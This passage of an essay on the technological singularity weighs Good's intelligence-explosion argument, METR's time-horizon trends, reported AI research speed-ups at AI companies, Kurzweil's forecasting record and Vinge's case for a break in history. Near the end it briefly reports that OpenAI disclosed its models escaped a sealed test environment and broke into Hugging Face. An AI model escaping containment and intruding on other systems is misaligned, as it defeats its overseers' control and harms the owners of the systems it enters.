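The slow growth since 2000 is evidence against Kurzweil's law, but not against an older argument for a singularity, which depends on what a sufficiently capable machine could do. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

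### A loop instead of a law

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

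This argument does not depend on fitting a curve to past events. It would be equally strong if every list of milestones were worthless or if the milestones fit a perfect hyperbola over four billion years, because the history of apes and printing presses can't show whether one AI system can build a better one. Good also thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but he had not derived the date from the loop, so his mistake is only weak evidence about whether the loop would work.

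Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that is better than its designers can improve on their work, but the next improvement may be harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out this step in Good's argument and show that an explosion need not follow. Good also compared his machine with one person, whereas thousands of researchers with a great deal of equipment build today's AI systems. A machine could surpass each of them and still work more slowly than all of them together, unless its owners could afford to run many copies.

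The owners of an artificial intelligence would also have to let it work on its own development. Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with a reason to expect this, because in 1993 he added competition to the causes of the singularity. He thought people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

For the loop to accelerate, each gain in capability has to increase the speed of research by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next gain. Suppose the first improvement to an AI system takes 24 months. In one case, each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the next one takes 1.5 times as much work. In the other, each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the next one takes twice as much work.

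| Improvement | Wait if speed doubles and work rises 1.5-fold | Wait if speed rises 1.5-fold and work doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 18 months | 32 months |
| 3rd | 13.5 months | 43 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 76 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 320 months |
| All of them | 96 months | no end date |

In the first case, the waits add up to eight years, just as the halving gaps between milestones added up to two centuries. In the second, the tenth improvement alone takes almost 27 years. AI speeds up AI research at every step in both cases, so evidence that AI helps its developers work faster is not enough to show that an explosion is coming.

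Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, which is high when developers need little computing power to reach a given level of capability. A one per cent rise in A changes the speed of further improvement in two ways. It changes it directly by a per cent, where a is usually well below 1 because the easiest ideas go first. It also makes AI systems p per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability speeds up research by r per cent. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

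a + pr > 1

Growth is exponential if the total is exactly 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the total stayed above 1 by any fixed amount, A would become infinite at a finite date, as in Moravec's equations.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the total to change as research proceeds, so the result could be only a temporary "growth spurt". AI may be good at improving some parts of the process and poor at improving others, which then hold back the whole process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

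### A century in a decade

Recent writers who expect AI to compress history mostly forecast something milder than Good's intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase "compressed 21st century" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

Amodei assumes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He also assumes that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes, drive most progress in biology, and that more talent would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He expects experiments, missing data and human institutions to prevent a much larger speed-up.

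A tenfold speed-up requires the steps that nobody can shorten to take less than a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials look like an obstacle. Amodei answers that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. He cites the Covid vaccines as an effective product that moved through trials quickly. His answer is reasonable for treatments with large and rapid effects, but less convincing for a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later.

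In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) extend the forecast to technology in general and argue that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. They assume that AI systems become roughly as good as people at research, and that total AI research effort then keeps growing at something like its recent rate. They estimate that rate at about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort. A feedback loop in software would make progress faster still, but their argument does not require one.

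The gap between those growth rates gives the forecast a large margin. If ideas get harder to find, progress can stay ten times as fast only if research effort also grows about ten times as fast, or by roughly 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Growth of 25-fold a year could slow enormously and still exceed 40 per cent. The forecast is more vulnerable where it assumes that thinking can replace everything else research needs. A thousand times as many AI chemists would not produce a thousand times as many results if they had to share the same laboratories.

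Both forecasts describe a jump to a faster pace of growth, which could then hold steady instead of accelerating further or becoming infinite. The jump would begin only once sufficiently capable AI exists, so the missing progress since 2000 doesn't refute either forecast.

### Time horizons and the choice of starting point

The most widely cited evidence that AI is already accelerating comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and test AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

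In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* and gave a doubling time for each of three starting points. The table projects each trend forward from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 250 hours |
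| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 1,770 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours | 28,000 hours |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. After three years, the figure is either six weeks of work or fourteen years, depending on the starting point chosen.

If growth had been a clean exponential, all three starting points would have given about the same doubling time, so the steady shortening is some evidence of acceleration. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days it had found for the whole period with its older tasks. But METR gave no margin for the figure since 2024, which relies on the fewest models. Choosing a starting point after looking at the chart can also produce a steeper segment by chance. There is an independent reason to expect a change around 2024, because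 developers had begun to use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, much more heavily. However, this could raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's revision added 73 tasks and removed 15, which lowered the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the old estimates imply a doubling every 187 days and the new ones every 148.

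Minutes may also be a misleading unit of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can take a system across this whole range, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fits that start in 2023 or 2024 exaggerate the growth in time horizons because they include the period when the leading models were crossing this range.

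It doesn't account for all of it, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Beyond the easy range, then, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 alone allows a doubling time of 76 to 182 days. A modest acceleration relative to the long-run trend therefore seems likely, but the estimate of 88.6 days is much too uncertain to justify the decimal place.

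The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In another January note, METR (2026) quoted an earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. A correction to the fitting method then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, as METR (2026) explained in March. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has stated since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

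Whether the doubling time will keep shrinking matters for the mathematics of the singularity. METR found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. That test predates most of the apparent acceleration, so it can't rule out a hyperbola now. An infinite time horizon would also be less extraordinary than an infinite population. It would mean only that AI no longer did worse as tasks got longer, which is true of people in some kinds of work.

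### A steadier measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year. Like the time horizons, the index supports a change of pace around 2024, but it shows no continuing acceleration among public models.

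Rising budgets and ordinary research can explain an increase of this size without any feedback from AI. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold rise in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, adds about 15 points to the index. They report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year before AI tools were much help. Together, these rates would add 16 to 18 points a year.

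Companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, so public models are an incomplete record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

### How much faster research has become

AI companies have reported large gains from using AI in their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these reports. Anthropic said that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding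 had grown 100-fold in six months.

These are the companies' own figures, and none measures the speed of research. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, as the small rise in releases among GitHub developers showed. A hundredfold increase in use shows researchers find the tools worth running, but the share could have started near zero.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its overall progress are much lower than its staff's estimates of how much AI raises their own productivity. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a public report from August in which Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and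 risks, Anthropic again reported no sustained twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

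| Figure for Anthropic | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | Staff productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | Self-reported in informal polls |
| 4-fold | Staff productivity with Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Self-reported in a survey |
| At least 1.5-fold | Speed of progress, September 2026 | Anthropic's own estimate |
| 1.9-fold (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in test scores since October 2025 | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |
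| About 2-fold (1.3 to 3) | Speed of progress, October 2026 | METR's judgement |

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because when individuals work faster, their company does not speed up as much. The test scores are better evidence, but they cover only a year. METR also acknowledged that the tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

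The figures in the November assessment and the September system card describe different things, so they need not conflict. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7, which is below two and consistent with the system card's estimate. METR's range also includes a twofold speed-up due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

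Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly, although its chief executive was calling for a slower pace at the time.

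### Slower progress on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons on real research tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different companies.

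METR's tests make a gap of this kind likely. Its tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people it times know little about the project. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when a computer scored it.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring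 philosophical arguments.

Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so this failure matters for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that other work requires. The loop could accelerate narrow abilities while medicine, law and management changed slowly. It could also stall if major advances in AI depend on judgement that the models lack.

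### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI's contribution then stays the same, progress is still exponential, at twice the old rate. Cunningham of METR and colleagues ask how much research each gain in capability requires and how much it contributes to further research.

By one set of estimates, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 15 per cent more research effort eventually produces about 15 per cent more efficiency. That gain raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by one point. The feedback loop between better models and faster research can therefore sustain itself only if one more point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

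They estimate the actual return from the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. The index had risen 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero, so the gain works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and the true return was probably lower, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

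The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The next table keeps their other numbers and substitutes the other estimates they cite.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which raises the required return. The calculation supports the conclusion that the threshold has probably not been reached yet, but it gives weaker support for any estimate of how far away it is.

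The return may also be rising, which the average since early 2025 would not show. Anthropic's staff reported being twice as productive with the company's best internal model in October as with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were accurate, and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher, the gain per point would exceed 15 per cent. But this report comes from the same informal polls that METR discounts, and they measure people's productivity at their own jobs rather than total research effort. The polls therefore can't establish that the loop has become self-sustaining, though they are a reason to repeat the calculation with better data.

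Computing power is the most immediate constraint. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI researchers generate ideas a hundred times as fast but have to test them on the same chips, most of those ideas will have to wait for testing. Some new algorithms also improve results only in very large models, so better ideas may need bigger training runs before they raise capability.

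Extra revenue can pay for more chips, which adds a second, slower feedback loop through the economy. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress over the following year, but it said it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

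Companies could replace much of this guesswork with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure how much additional capability improves research. A company could give comparable teams the same computing power but different models, then compare how far each team advanced. Until someone publishes such a trial, estimates of this effect, the most important number in Good's argument, have to come from staff surveys and test scores.

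## How dated predictions of the singularity have turned out

Good's feedback loop doesn't imply a date. Writers who wanted one extrapolated a curve or used their own judgement, and enough of their dates have passed to compare the predictions with events. Von Foerster's date for infinite population passed in November 2026. Other predicted dates passed earlier, and a few are still to come.

### Adams, McKenna and Vinge

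Henry Adams finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on the first day of 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, ending in 1900. Under his square-root rule, the electric phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of √17.5 years, or about four, would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, which gave him his other date of about 2025.

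The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in months, thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay, and if he had counted in centuries, it would have done so in about 2205. Repeated square roots also approach one, so under his rule later phases would continue forever, each lasting slightly more than a year. Adams got a final date only by stopping after the ethereal phase.

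He was also vague about what would happen at the limit, so nobody could have told in 1921 whether he was wrong. Thought might enter a long stationary period or gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

The American writer Terence McKenna derived his "timewave" from the order of the hexagrams in the *I Ching*, a Chinese divination text. He claimed that it measured novelty in history, in cycles that each last a sixty-fourth as long as the one before: about 4,300 years, then 67 years, 384 days, six days and so on. Such cycles converge on an end date, but the ratio alone does not determine it. McKenna set the date by starting the 67-year cycle at the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, which gave mid-November 2012. He later moved it to 21 December 2012 to match the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar, but that day passed uneventfully.

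Vinge was more careful in his 1993 essay. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but nobody can be sure the means were missing then until someone succeeds. The later limit of 2030 has not yet passed. A 25-year range is easier to get right than a single day, but Vinge did name an event that people could recognise.

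### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil has made hundreds of dated predictions, enough to calculate a success rate. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His well-known figure of 86 per cent counts the first two groups as correct.

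He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or two. He argued that the book made forecasts by decade, and that his critics had thought he was off by decades or centuries. He had forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. IBM planned to start running such a machine in 2012, so he considered himself off by only a few years. But that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one in existence when he wrote.

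Kurzweil also read his predictions generously. He marked as correct his claim that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, citing music players that people clipped to their shirts. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers, which allowed him to say that most portable computers had no keyboard.

Kurzweil accused his critics of being selective too. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil considered right. The complaint is reasonable, and answering it requires grading the whole list.

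### Other people's grades

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine did so, though most rated only some of the predictions. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia gave harsher ratings. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

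In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions the book made about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12 per cent of the ratings were "true" and 52 per cent "false". All the graders agreed on only five predictions, which they rated false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality.

In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu, working alone, rated Kurzweil's forecasts from a Wikipedia list that covers several books. He found that 4 of the 59 he could rate were correct, or 7 of 62 on a more lenient count.

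| Graders | Year predicted | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985–2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the others. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score would still be 78 per cent.

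Partial credit matters more, because many of the predictions join several claims with "and", and Luu counts the whole prediction as false if any part fails. Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60 per cent chance of coming true. A grader who gives credit for each part would award 60 per cent on average, while a grader who requires all three would pass such a prediction only 22 per cent of the time.

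Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marks the prediction false because it required both. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* agrees that Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms but still gives him credit, because people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction. The credit seems fair, since neural nets were the part that mattered.

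Some predictions are worded too vaguely for anyone to grade. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong singles out a prediction about "the growing component of most employment's being concerned with the employee's own learning" and asks what Kurzweil is talking about. In both of Armstrong's exercises, about a tenth of the ratings were "cannot decide".

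The sample of predictions also differs. Kurzweil had earlier divided his forecasts into 108 predictions and counted 102 of them as successes, or 94 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses that count and the difficulty of scoring him at all. Wikipedia's list leaves out one of his best forecasts, that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, as one did in 1997. It also leaves out some of his worst. In 2001 he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, as Luu points out, he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted.

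Luu also objects that Armstrong's percentages count votes rather than predictions. When Luu averaged the votes on each of the 105 predictions for 2019, only 3 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false". Averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, so both numbers understate how definite the graders were, but the graders clearly leaned towards "false".

A success rate is weak evidence about the law of accelerating returns unless the predictions depend on it. The prediction for 2019 that graders rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue, followed by the prediction that privacy would be. The few predictions that Luu judged correct include one that there would be no global economic collapse. A person could have made all three without knowing about the law.

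Kurzweil's misses are more informative than his hits because so many of them err in the same direction. He usually expected things too early, and his twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. His economic forecasts were also premature. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024, and that Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

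If Ray Kurzweil's dates are typically ten years early, his 1999 forecast of human-level AI for 2029 should come true in 2039. If change typically takes twice as long as he predicts, it should come true in 2059. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI well before then, so AI may be an exception to his usual error.

### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil has defined this forecast in different ways. AI Impacts quotes his 2005 wording, in which computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, quotes a stronger version in which an AI can "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass the Turing test, which is a typed conversation, without being able to repair a boiler or run a laboratory.

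A formal bet will test the weaker version. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that people understand one another because they have bodies, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that nobody had explained how a computer would acquire the knowledge these provide.

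The rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) are demanding. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges order the candidates by how human they seem.

This test is much harder than the ones machines have passed so far, because two hours give a judge far more opportunity than five minutes to catch a contradiction. It also penalises abilities that people lack, so a very capable machine would have to hide them. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil did not accept this as a pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and expected a long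 period of dubious claims. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

Forecasters have come to expect Kurzweil to win. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent. The Manifold figure may be lower partly because the question requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce that he has won. A machine able to pass would not count if nobody organised the two-hour interviews.

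### How far opinion has moved

AI researchers' forecasts have also moved closer to Kurzweil's. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. A year later, they gave it the same chance by 2047. A thirteen-year shift in one year suggests that many of them had little basis for their answers.

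Current forecasts still differ by two decades, partly because they describe different achievements.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Pass several language and reasoning tests and learn a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other tasks | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Outperform nine-tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
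| Expert panel | The same | 2050 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The other two come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Both are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The institute's definition excludes physical work but covers every other occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. Based on recent test results, the institute also thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

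The AI Futures Project relies more heavily on a trend. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If horizons keep doubling at that rate from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, they will reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, between about September 2028 and early 2029. This is close to Kurzweil's date, but the trend is based on software tasks that a computer can score, and a small change in the doubling time would shift the date considerably.

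Agreement among forecasters is not strong evidence in this field. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that earlier forecasts of human-level AI had not converged on any date, and that expert judgement about timing was generally poor. Today's forecasters can observe much more capable systems, but they also read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made their estimates independently.

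### "In the singularity"

Some people think the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, rejected Altman's claim. Their objection, as summarised in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), is that AI can sometimes appear to go rogue but cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that nobody knows what "singularity" means. He noted that Elon Musk had made the claim before, and so had Altman, in a blog post that never defined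 the term.

Marcus is right that whether the singularity has arrived depends mostly on how it is defined. If it means superhuman intelligence, as it did for Vinge, or Kurzweil's billionfold expansion of human intelligence, it has not arrived. If it means only that AI helps to improve AI, it has arrived, but by a similar standard it arrived when computers began helping to design computers. Riemer and Peter's objection is too strong if it implies that AI contributes nothing to its successors, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. The evidence still does not show that this process has become self-sustaining.

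Human-level AI is easier to rule out for now, at least in Kurzweil's stronger sense. In METR's November tests, the models failed to design any useful new tests of AI, work that human researchers do for a living.

In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin revisited his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in a post called "The Singularity has been postponed". The review had accepted computing's record of progress but doubted that biotechnology was keeping up. That contrast still fits the evidence fairly well two decades later, since AI has advanced enormously and life expectancy has not.

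### What a hit would prove

If a machine passes the test by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve much credit. He named the year in 1999, when few experts expected human-level AI so soon, and he has kept to it. A correct date would do less to support his law, because much of his reasoning for the date has already failed. The computing power he originally estimated for a brain still cost far more than $1,000 in 2023, and today's leading systems did not come from studying the brain.

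Forecasters now expect a pass even without relying on the law. Suppose the law guarantees a pass by 2029, and the chance of one is 85 per cent even if the law is false. Someone who gave the law a 50 per cent chance beforehand should raise it only to 54 per cent after a pass. Judged from 1999, when a pass seemed much less likely, it would be stronger evidence for the law, but every forecast that has failed since then would also count more heavily against it.

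A miss should be more damaging, but Kurzweil has already said how he would interpret a narrow one. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil writes that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". This is a fair answer to people who expect machines to need centuries. It is harder to accept from someone who says that information technology follows "amazingly precise" exponential trajectories. By his own formula, computing power per dollar grows nearly thirtyfold in those four years.

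## What it would mean for history to end

A correct prediction of the date would not prove that history would end. Machines could pass every test by 2029 and compress a century of progress into the following decade, and future historians might still treat this as another period of history, like the industrial revolution. The claim that history would end requires an explanation of why this change would differ in kind from earlier ones.

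The physicist Eric Chaisson does not think the singularity would end history. He compares galaxies, animals and aircraft by the rate at which energy flows through each gram. As Eden points out, Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step is no more important than earlier leaps in complexity. That may be true, but the history of a species can still end, as the Neanderthals' did soon after modern humans arrived.

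### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his case for a break in history on the speed of problem-solving. Animals mostly solve problems at the speed of natural selection, which requires each solution to be tested in the world. People can test solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to do this much faster than people would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. Those machines would then drive events, and forecasts based on human abilities would fail.

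Vinge did not consider acceleration alone a singularity. He thought von Neumann had apparently meant ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If such minds proved impossible, he expected hardware to stop improving once its design became too complex for engineers to manage. The result would probably look like a golden age, but progress would have ended, so history could end through stagnation as well as through rapid change.

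Vinge wrote that science fiction writers were the first to notice the problem, because their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not imagine. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015) describes how Vinge used this idea in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. A few people wake from suspended animation after fifty million years and find that humanity has vanished. One of them argues that the rest of humanity passed beyond human understanding rather than dying out, and nobody can work out what became of them.

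However, a novelist's difficulty is only limited evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster can often manage with much less knowledge than a novelist, who has to know what the characters want and do next.

### Speed, intelligence and foresight

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would have nearly two years to think in each minute of ours. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

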